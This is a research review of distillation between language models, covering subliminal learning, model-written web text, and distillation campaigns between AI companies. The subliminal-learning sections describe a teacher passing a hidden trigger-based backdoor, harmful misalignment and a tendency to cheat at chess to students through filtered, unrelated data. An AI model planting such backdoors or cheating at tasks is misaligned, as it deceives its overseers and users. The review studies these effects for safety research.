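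These results fit the theories better than they first appear to. Roe and colleagues implanted unusual traits, so the models' pretrained leanings should have pulled the chain back towards normal. The trait in the earlier chain of ten Qwen students faded too. The implanted traits grew reliably only when Roe and colleagues trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, and started the next cycle from that model's parameters. This pushes the model further from its starting point each time. Restarting from the original model in each cycle almost always stopped the growth.

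### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Removing biased text from the training data may not be enough, because a student can acquire a trait from text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely repeated the original procedure:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves a particular animal.
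2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best training setting. Cloud and colleagues had also used misaligned teachers, which gave harmful or deceptive answers. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that students inherited the misalignment from the teachers' number sequences, code and reasoning traces.

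Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that more complicated traits transfer too. They trained students on general instructions or number sequences after filtering out material related to those traits.

| Teacher's trait | Original model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answers in French if the prompt includes a woman's name | | 23.5% | 95.5% |
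| Tries to cheat at computer chess | 10.9% | 58.3% | nearly 100% |

The second trait is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The student never answered in French when the prompt had a man's name or no name, so it had learned the trigger as well as the behaviour. In a harder test, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network. Its student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This transfer required soft labels, and the predictions of a student trained on generated text explained none of the variation. Every student fell short of its teacher, so these experiments don't show a way for students to surpass their teachers.

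### Why the starting point matters

Subliminal learning usually requires teacher and student to start from the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a different model, Nemotron, on answers from their letter-counting Qwen teacher. Nemotron then counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control.

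Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this transfer for one small training step. In a simplified example, a model has two parameters, a and b, that both start at zero. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its score for naming owls is 2a + b. Training the teacher to name owls raises a by 0.2 and b by 0.1, which raises the owl score by 0.5 and the number output by 0.3. The student starts with the same parameters and trains only to match the teacher's number output. This raises a and b by 0.15 each, which also raises the student's owl score by 0.45. A model with a different starting point connects its outputs to its parameters differently. If its owl score were b − 2a, the same step would lower the score by 0.15.

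In general, let Δ be the teacher's change in parameters, and let J be a matrix of how strongly each output on the training data responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs shift by about JΔ, and the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. How far that step goes in the teacher's direction depends on

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative, and is positive whenever the teacher's change affects the training outputs at all. The argument needs a shared starting point because, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains, it makes J the same for both models. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem guarantees only the first step, and that a teacher which has moved far from the start may be harder to follow. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence from digit classifiers that the alignment can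 last through many steps.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more specific explanation for language models. Telling a teacher to love cats shifts its internal activations in roughly one direction, and training a student on numbers the teacher writes shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. Preferences also did not transfer for animals whose direction could not change the original model's answers, such as raccoons and frogs. A single direction does not explain everything, though. Dubiński and colleagues optimized a single direction for letter counting, and it got no counts right above those in the training data, while their best student got 11.1% of them right.

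### How fragile the effect is

Most of these experiments used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network instead of all its parameters. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole network. Blank and colleagues also saw it only with small add-ons.

Whether a trait transfers depends just as much on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time without Qwen's standard opening instruction, which it had seen throughout training. When Nief and colleagues changed the name in that instruction from Qwen to ChatGPT for both training and testing, the figure rose to 97.9%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that even shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal.

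Other work suggests that the effect occurs in more settings than the number experiments imply. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's answers and wrote nothing for it to copy. Traits such as rudeness still transferred in some pairings, but three of the twelve, all involving Llama models, showed no transfer.

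If a student model accidentally picks up its teacher's favourite animal from number sequences, that seems unlikely to matter much in practice. Ordinary distillation data is a greater concern because it covers many subjects and often includes material related to the trait being passed on.

### Whether safety training survives

Askin and colleagues tested that more realistic case. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmful advice and used it to teach a copy of the original, safe model. The training prompts were harmless, and another AI model removed any of the teacher's answers that still looked harmful. The teacher gave harmful but coherent answers to 83.3% of test questions, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The table shows the students' results.

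| Method | Trained on general prompts | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on generated text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Soft labels | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The student's earlier safety training did not stop it from picking up the teacher's traits, even in on-policy distillation, where the student wrote all the text itself. The general prompts included requests for advice, so the training data was much closer to the test than number sequences would have been. Training on mathematics problems transferred the traits far less, although the student saw over six times as many of these problems as general prompts.

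To separate the teacher's influence from that of the text, Askin and colleagues also had one misaligned Qwen model supply soft labels for answers written by another. The student's average rate of harmful answers changed by 35 to 40 percentage points when they switched the teacher, but by at most 4 when they switched the model that wrote the answers, so checking the text is a poor substitute for checking the teacher.

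Good behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students a safe teacher, all three methods reduced harmful answers to nearly the original model's level, without any examples chosen for safety. They suggest that transferring safety worked better than transferring misalignment because the students had received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them. The safe teacher may mostly have restored the effects of that training.

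The evidence on refusals is less direct, because these experiments measured harmful advice, not whether a model declines dangerous requests. For refusals due to lack of knowledge, Becker and colleagues found that the number in the training data poorly predicts how often a student will refuse. Subliminal transfer is much weaker when the student starts from a different base model than the teacher, so the teacher's refusals would probably have to appear in the training data for such a student to learn them. This bears on AI companies' claims that unauthorized copies of their models lack safeguards, since someone copying a model's mathematical or programming ability has little reason to collect its refusals.

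A student can also lose a fault its teacher had. Sampling at low temperature reduces scattered errors, filters catch visible faults, and many implanted traits weaken from one generation to the next. Narrow training data also helps, but the students trained only on a misaligned teacher's mathematics still gave harmful answers about four times as often as the original model.

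## Model-written text in web training data

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the teacher. But developers who pretrain on web pages also train on the outputs of other companies' models, usually without knowing which models or how much text. People paste chatbot answers into forums, share whole conversations, publish generated articles and release datasets of model answers. Crawlers collect these pages along with other pages. The best-known collection is Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of billions of pages that many developers use for pretraining.

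In an appendix to DeepSeek's R1 report, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind R1, learned only from web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. They add that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly.

Training on model-written text from the web is a form of distillation. But a developer who distils on purpose picks a strong teacher and asks it the questions the student most needs to practise. On the web, other people chose the prompts, often to fill a marketing page. The teacher may be old or weak, and the page rarely says which model it was.

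People also choose which chatbot answers to post, and it is unknown how well they choose. If a chatbot is right 70% of the time and people post its right answers twice as often as its wrong ones, 82% of the posted answers are right. If people instead favour answers that sound confident, or post mistakes because they are funny, their choices could lower the quality of the posted answers.

### How much of the web models write

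Researchers estimate the amount with detectors, programs that classify text as human-written or model-written. Detectors miss some model-written pages and raise false alarms on some human ones. Suppose models wrote 5% of all pages, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of human pages. A survey would then report

0.90 × 5% + 0.01 × 95% = 5.45%

To recover the true share, researchers can reverse the calculation:

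true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

which gives (5.45 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 5%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in this example, but often they do not. If the detector caught only 36% of model-written pages, a true share of 17% would appear as 7%.

The largest recent survey, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled Common Crawl pages in every language. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* also used Common Crawl, but only English pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages by the month the Internet Archive first saved them. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from the marketing firm Graphite, covers only English articles with a publication date.

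| | Sample | Detector and errors | Model-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages from crawls between 2019 and August 2026 | Two open detectors, with a correction for both kinds of error | 24% of all pages in August 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | 490,000 pages from crawls between 2021 and July 2026 | Open Pangram, which flagged about 1% of pages before ChatGPT; no correction | 10% of all pages in July 2026; 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
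| Dolezal and colleagues | Pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025 | Pangram v3, with no errors on texts over 50 words in small tests | 35% of new pages by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 articles published between 2020 and March 2026 | Average of three detectors, with 1.4–1.8% false alarms and 0.1–2.0% misses | 49.9% of new articles in early 2026 |

The first three surveys count pages that a model wrote or substantially edited, while Graphite counts articles that are mostly model-written. Correcting for Graphite's error rates with the formula only changes its result from 49.9% to 49.6%. But Graphite measured its miss rate on unedited articles that three models wrote from a standard prompt, and these are probably easier to detect than model-written articles on the web. Its earlier survey, which Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) covered, used one detector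 with a 4.2% false alarm rate and gave results 3.3 percentage points higher on average.

The share of model-written pages is higher among new pages than among all pages because a crawl includes many pages that predate chatbots. Pew's 35% is a rough figure for new pages, since only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date and those pages are not a random sample. As new pages accumulate, the share among all pages can keep rising even while the share among new articles stays near 50%, as Graphite has found since early 2025. This doesn't explain why the rise sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 afterwards, according to Visokay and colleagues. Shops and small businesses may have started using models for their ordinary pages later than publishers did for articles.

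Widely read pages probably contain less model-written text than other pages. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by centrality, meaning how many well-linked domains link to them. The share of model-written text was 11.6% on the most central domains, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union, and 27.5% on the least central 90%. It was 29.5% on .com domains but only about 6% on .gov and .edu. They also cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in summer 2025, which found detectable AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets. Graphite reports that generated articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT results.

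The surveys by Pew and by Visokay and colleagues are hard to reconcile. Both used Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages, one month apart, but Pew flagged 10% of English pages, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for English-only pages and 20% for pages that mix English with another language. The detector caught about 72.5% of fully generated English text in benchmarks, and correcting Pew's figure with that rate raises it only to about 13%. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little text, which removed 42% of all captures. Their settings also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% for Pew's.

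It is unclear how much of the gap these choices explain. The stated range for the 24% estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, is therefore probably too narrow. The 17% estimate for pages with no English is especially uncertain because the detector caught only 36% of model-written text in the multilingual benchmark.

None of these surveys measures the model-written share of the tokens left after a developer filters and reweights the crawl, which is the figure that matters most for distillation.

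### Models that give another company's name

In December 2024, the researcher Lucas Beyer reported that DeepSeek-V3 had identified itself as ChatGPT in five of eight attempts, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*. TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* added that the model gave instructions for OpenAI's API when asked about DeepSeek's, and that it told some of the same jokes as GPT-4.

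Identity confusion of this kind is common. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found it in 7 of 27 models, and *Just Ask* (2026) found it in 11 of 41. In *STEMMA* (2026), the models that named the wrong company as their developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A little ChatGPT text may be enough to make another model call itself ChatGPT, because the total amount matters less than its share of the passages in which an assistant states its name. If a huge crawl contains only 20,000 such passages and 15,000 of them name ChatGPT, a model that reproduces its data will call itself ChatGPT 75% of the time. Developers can correct this with a few examples of the right name. The Chinese company iFlytek has since fixed the problem in its Spark model, which had apparently named OpenAI as its developer. A model that gives its own name correctly may therefore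 have trained on as much of a rival's text as one that doesn't.

A model can pick up a wrong name for itself from web pages, from data its developer bought, or from deliberate copying. Li and colleagues list a case in which GPT-4 called itself GPT-3. Web text is the simplest explanation, since people had written a great deal about GPT-3 before GPT-4 existed. In another case, Google's Gemini-Pro said it was Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. This suggests that the name came from its Chinese training data, but doesn't show how Google obtained that data.

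Li and colleagues compared the outputs of models that misidentified themselves with those of the models they named. The outputs differed considerably, and the researchers concluded that the false identities were hallucinations and that the models were not replicas. This is good evidence that the developers had not just renamed someone else's model. It is much weaker evidence against distillation, because a student trained on some of a rival's answers and a lot of other text would also write differently from the rival.

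A wrong name is also weak evidence of deliberate copying. Suppose one developer in ten copies a rival on purpose, and 30% of the copiers' models give a wrong name, compared with 25% of other models. A wrong name then raises the probability of deliberate copying from 10% to only about 12%. Careful copiers can also delete the rival's name from their data, which would make a wrong name even less informative.

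In DeepSeek's case, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubted that accidental exposure would produce such similar responses, according to unwire.pro. The similar jokes are better evidence against this explanation than the name is, though ChatGPT's jokes and OpenAI's instructions are also common on the web. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues add that they did not intentionally include OpenAI's text in the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining.

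These denials are incomplete. The statement about web pages and e-books concerns the base model, but the model that called itself ChatGPT had also been fine-tuned on other data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that DeepSeek also licenses data from unnamed outside suppliers, so a supplier could have sold it model-written answers. Exposure to model-written text on the web is enough to explain the wrong name, but ruling out other explanations would take other evidence, such as records of who queried OpenAI's service.

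### Assistant behaviour before assistant training

A base model has had only pretraining, which teaches it to continue text rather than answer requests. If it behaves like an assistant anyway, it may have learned this from chatbot answers on the web. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones.

But LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, also refused some harmful requests. Pythia, another model trained on older text, refused 13% of harmful requests. People refuse requests in ordinary writing, so a model can learn to refuse without training on chatbot text. Chatbot text may have raised the refusal rate in newer models, but they also differ in size and in how their developers selected the data. One reader of the study suggested that removing harmful text from the pretraining data could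 itself make refusals more likely.

Other assistant skills also appear without much exposure to chatbots. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, showed an untuned Llama 2 model an average of nine example exchanges before each request, and the model performed about as well as strong fine-tuned models. Meta had collected that model's pretraining data before ChatGPT's release.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activations of chat models that corresponds to acting as an assistant. When the researchers pushed the matching base models in that direction, the models began to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. The association with being an AI seems to come mostly from later training. Assistant behaviour is therefore an even weaker sign of accidental distillation than a model giving the wrong name for itself, which at least requires training text that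 mentions the other company.

### What the exposure does to a model

Unplanned exposure to model-written text may help a student model. Guo and colleagues write that V3-Base was trained on a large volume of mathematical and programming text, including reasoning traces, which enabled it to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to improve on. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that V3-Base was already more accurate than GPT-4o on reasoning problems, and that this strength may come partly from other models' outputs. If so, the student surpassed a model that was probably one of its accidental teachers. But most of its training text came from elsewhere, so the result is weak evidence about whether a teacher's ability limits its student's. Such exposure is also not essential, since DeepSeek improved an older Qwen model's reasoning by reinforcement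 learning alone.

The most relevant experiments use text that researchers generated on purpose. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on various data mixtures. When a third of the data consisted of web pages that a model had rephrased, large training runs reached the same loss five to ten times faster than on ordinary web text. Training only on model-written textbooks gave a notably higher loss on many kinds of text. A share of 24% or even 33% is therefore not harmful in itself. However, the benefit may not carry over to generated articles on the web, because many of them probably began as a short prompt, whereas rephrased pages keep the facts that people wrote.

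Under Dohmatob and colleagues' more pessimistic linear theory, raising the generated share from 1% to 24% multiplies the lasting error by 576, from 0.0001 to 0.058 in the earlier example. The theory assumes that all the generated text is wrong in the same way, which is unlikely when many models and human editors produce it.

Newer theoretical work is less pessimistic. According to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), models can keep improving if enough good original content keeps arriving. Progress then depends on how fast the models learn, how much of the data in each training round is real, and how quickly biases in the data are corrected.

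Dolezal and colleagues found that model-generated web pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. A student model trained on them might absorb these traits. Factual errors did not rise significantly as the share of model-written text rose from month to month, but with only 33 monthly samples, the study could have missed a modest effect. On this evidence, a loss of variety is a more immediate concern than false statements.

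### Screening the data

A model developer could run a detector over the crawl and discard every page it flags. With Open Pangram's error rates for English-only pages, this would reduce a model-written share of 33% to about 12% and discard 4.5% of the human-written pages. Among pages that mix English with another language, it would discard 28.5% of the human-written ones. Visokay and colleagues also tried Pangram 4, a commercial detector, which flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. But its developer charges by the word, and pretraining datasets can contain trillions of words.

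*SynthSentry* (2026) proposes scoring a dataset for model-written text before training. It leaves entire model families out when building its detector, then tests whether the detector recognises text from those families. This matters for web data because new models keep appearing and nobody knows which ones wrote a given page.

DeepSeek's published description of its filters lists hate speech, pornography, spam and possible copyright infringement, but not model-written text. A spam filter will catch some of the worst generated pages. It may also be more useful than a filter for model-written text, because a correct explanation from a chatbot can be better training data than a careless one from a person. Classifying pages as human-written or model-written is also becoming harder, since people now often draft with a model and then edit the result.

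## Distillation between AI companies and the spread of frontier capability

Records of who sent requests to a company's models are better evidence of deliberate copying than a student model that misidentifies itself. American companies have published summaries of their records since early 2026, and these are good evidence that Chinese companies have collected American models' outputs on a very large scale. It is much harder to establish how much those outputs improved the Chinese models.

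### What American companies and agencies report

In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) named more companies and gave larger numbers.

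| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million, May to July | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Tool use, coding, reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | 13 million | | Tool use, coding |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning traces, grading of answers |
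| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning traces, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Coding sessions |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total, although some of the increase may come from better detection. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports an earlier count of 28.8 million exchanges by operators linked to Alibaba between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

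Anthropic's figures count exchanges with Claude, which don't all correspond to training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers its answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training systems. But the figures leave out anything these companies took from OpenAI or Google.

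Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but outsiders cannot check them without its logs. It also competes with the companies it names and supports limits on exports of advanced chips to China. In February, Anthropic argued that rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on American models and are therefore not evidence that the limits have failed. Anthropic is well placed to count exchanges with Claude, but it cannot inspect a rival's training run to see what those exchanges contributed.

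Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make a stronger claim in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, they call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". That inference is weak, because a company may collect a lot of cheap data that makes little difference to its models.

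The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had been released that January, so these two models could have contributed only to later updates of DeepSeek's models.

Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese developers' own descriptions of their work. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In another, from April 2025,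 Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scored and refined it before training smaller Qwen models. The documents show that distillation from American models is an ordinary technique in China, but not that Chinese companies built their best models that way.

### Replies, and borrowing in other directions

Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard way to develop AI. A US official told Reuters that, at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Government documents in the review encourage companies to use distillation but do not instruct them to distil American models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese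 AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). DeepSeek's denial covers only R1's reasoning data and the deliberate use of OpenAI's text late in pretraining.

American companies distil their rivals too. In *The distillation panic*, published on Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert quotes Elon Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered, "Partly." Lambert adds that the latest Nemotron models from the American chipmaker Nvidia learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He thinks most start-ups and smaller research groups have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. He objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because it associates an ordinary technique with the fraud and unauthorised access he considers the real offence.

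Thinking Machines Lab, also American, pretrained its Inkling model independently but started fine-tuning it with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The American agencies say that Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on GPT-4o's outputs. If they are right, and if K2.5 inherited anything from that training, Inkling is at the end of a distillation chain that began at OpenAI and passed through Moonshot in China.

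### How large the gap is

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In January 2026, the group reported that every model at the top of the index since 2023 had been American. Chinese models had reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with delays ranging from four to 14 months.

Other estimates suggest a smaller or shrinking gap. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that open models take half as long to catch up with each generation as with the one before. But it measures the time to match the first closed model of a generation, such as the first reasoning model. The leading company may have improved well beyond that model by then, so the delay can halve without open models getting closer to the current leader. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as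 finding that China has effectively closed the performance gap.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the test. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese models come closer on practical programming tasks than on abstract puzzles.

The gap between a leader and a follower can also grow in points while staying the same in months. If the leader improves by 12 points a year, a follower six months behind trails by six points. If the leader's pace then doubles and the follower stays six months behind, it trails by 12 points, even though it still learns from the leader in the same way.

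### Why a narrowing gap does not reveal its cause

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The size of the gap cannot settle this, because any of these factors would narrow it.

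Followers can also copy ideas without copying outputs. SemiAnalysis describes how other companies identify a leader's key advance, work out how it was done and build their own version. Once OpenAI had shown that a model could improve by reasoning at length, its rivals knew the approach was worth trying. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* reports another explanation from people in the field: DeepSeek releases a strong pretrained model that anyone can use, and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap through their own later training. A company that starts from such a model saves most of the cost of pretraining without sending any requests to an American service.

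CNAS considers distillation a serious threat but doubts that anyone can infer its contribution from the pattern of scores. For example, Chinese models could be relatively stronger at programming than at abstract puzzles because programming is easier to distil, or because companies with limited computing power concentrate on skills that earn money. Separating the two explanations would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the data nor the starting model.

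Many university groups and start-ups have access to the same American models, so if Lambert is right that most of them distil, distillation is not enough to produce a leading model. Some of the companies that did catch up may still have needed it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain and how much computing power is available for training. Just Security expects the benefit to vary with the skill being taught and the model's architecture too.

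Even a perfect experiment might not produce a single percentage. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers use distilled data mainly to give a model a starting point, and that the larger gains come from reinforcement learning with checkable answers. But reinforcement learning needs a model that already solves some of the problems. Suppose a model scores 20 with neither kind of training, 40 with distillation alone, 45 with reinforcement learning alone and 70 with both:

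| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without distillation | 20 | 45 |
| With distillation | 40 | 70 |

Distillation adds 20 points on its own and 25 when added to reinforcement learning, so it accounts for either 40% or 50% of the total improvement, depending on the comparison. The two sides in the Reuters report could agree on all such figures and still disagree about the main cause.

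### How much data the followers took

Comparing the amount of data taken with the amount training requires can at least show whether distillation could have had a large effect. CNAS cites an estimate by Lambert that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. It compares this with an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says that even divided among three companies, the volume taken was orders of magnitude greater.

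That is not true of DeepSeek itself. The table applies the same estimate of tokens per exchange to each company's share.

| Company | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |
| Moonshot AI | 32–85 billion | 5–13 times |
| MiniMax | 122–325 billion | 19–51 times |

MiniMax took more than ten times as much, but DeepSeek took less than it had used in its own fine-tuning run. The estimate also assumes that exchanges had the same average length for all three companies.

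By the same method, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 9% to 25% of the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3. This is a huge amount for fine-tuning, but much of it may be repetition. In a long coding session, each new request usually includes the whole conversation so far. A session of ten exchanges that each add 1,000 tokens would process 55,000 tokens in total, of which only 10,000 are new text.

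The volume of exchanges was certainly large enough to matter. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gained more than 20 points on competition mathematics after training on only 1,000 traces, and DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train each of R1's students. Anthropic also says that distillation substantially improved programming, reasoning and tool use in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the companies had taken. But because a thousand examples can have a large effect, another hundred million may add little, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model improved.

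CNAS argues that these companies face strong competition, so spending so much on distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it brought no benefit. This is good evidence that the companies expect a benefit, but not that the benefit is large, since using a model's answers may just be cheaper than hiring experts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* gives cost as the likely reason Chinese companies prefer distillation, and says that Zyphra distils for the same reason. China has plenty of experts who could write the data instead.

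### Whether a distiller can take the lead

Many commentators believe that a company that relies on distillation can never take the lead. Gradient Flow writes that relying too heavily on distillation limits how capable a Chinese model can become. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes a White House memorandum of April 2026, which says that models built through unauthorised distillation do not reproduce the full performance of the original, although they can seem comparable on selected benchmarks.

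A student model can, in principle, surpass its teachers. The teacher's ability is a ceiling only for a student that learns solely by imitating one teacher and reproduces its outputs exactly. According to the American agencies, the accused companies try to take the best skills of each American model, so a student could combine several teachers' strengths. The companies also pretrain their own models and use reinforcement learning, which can teach a student solutions that no teacher wrote. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. A student that learns from graded attempts does not copy the grader's answers, so it could become better than the grader at solving problems if the grades are accurate enough.

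Timing is a greater obstacle. A distiller has to wait until the teacher is available, then collect its outputs and train on them, while the leader keeps improving. The follower's position when it releases its model is

lead = gains from its own training − losses in copying − the leader's progress during the delay

Suppose the leader improves by one point a month, copying loses two points, and the follower needs five months. To take the lead, the follower must gain more than seven points from its own training. Each month cut from the delay lowers that threshold by one point. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. But no distiller can start before the leader gives somebody access, so the leader can lengthen the delay by keeping its best model private.

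Followers have already taken the lead on individual tasks. scaling01 reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first in WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages built by two models, ahead of all others including Anthropic's Fable. According to the American agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If both reports are right, a student surpassed one of its teachers on this task.

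The WebDev Arena win is limited evidence of capability, because the benchmark measures what people prefer, and the early chatbot imitators showed how easily a student can earn good ratings for style. The models' inference budgets may also have differed. Kimi K3's result on KernelBench is harder to explain by style, because that benchmark tests whether a model can write fast, correct code for graphics processors. On that benchmark, scaling01 places Kimi K3 at the frontier, though not clearly ahead of it. A student could be expected to catch up with or overtake its teacher on this kind of task, since a computer can check whether the code works and measure its speed, which gives reinforcement learning a reliable reward.

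Lebovic makes a similar case for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 in cybersecurity and argues that the White House's description was true only until a few months before the memorandum. His example counts against the claim that distilled models are always inferior, but it would show a student surpassing its teacher only if GLM 5.1 had been distilled from one of the models it beat. Anthropic reported a campaign aimed at cybersecurity skills, but that report concerns preparations for a later version, GLM 5.3.

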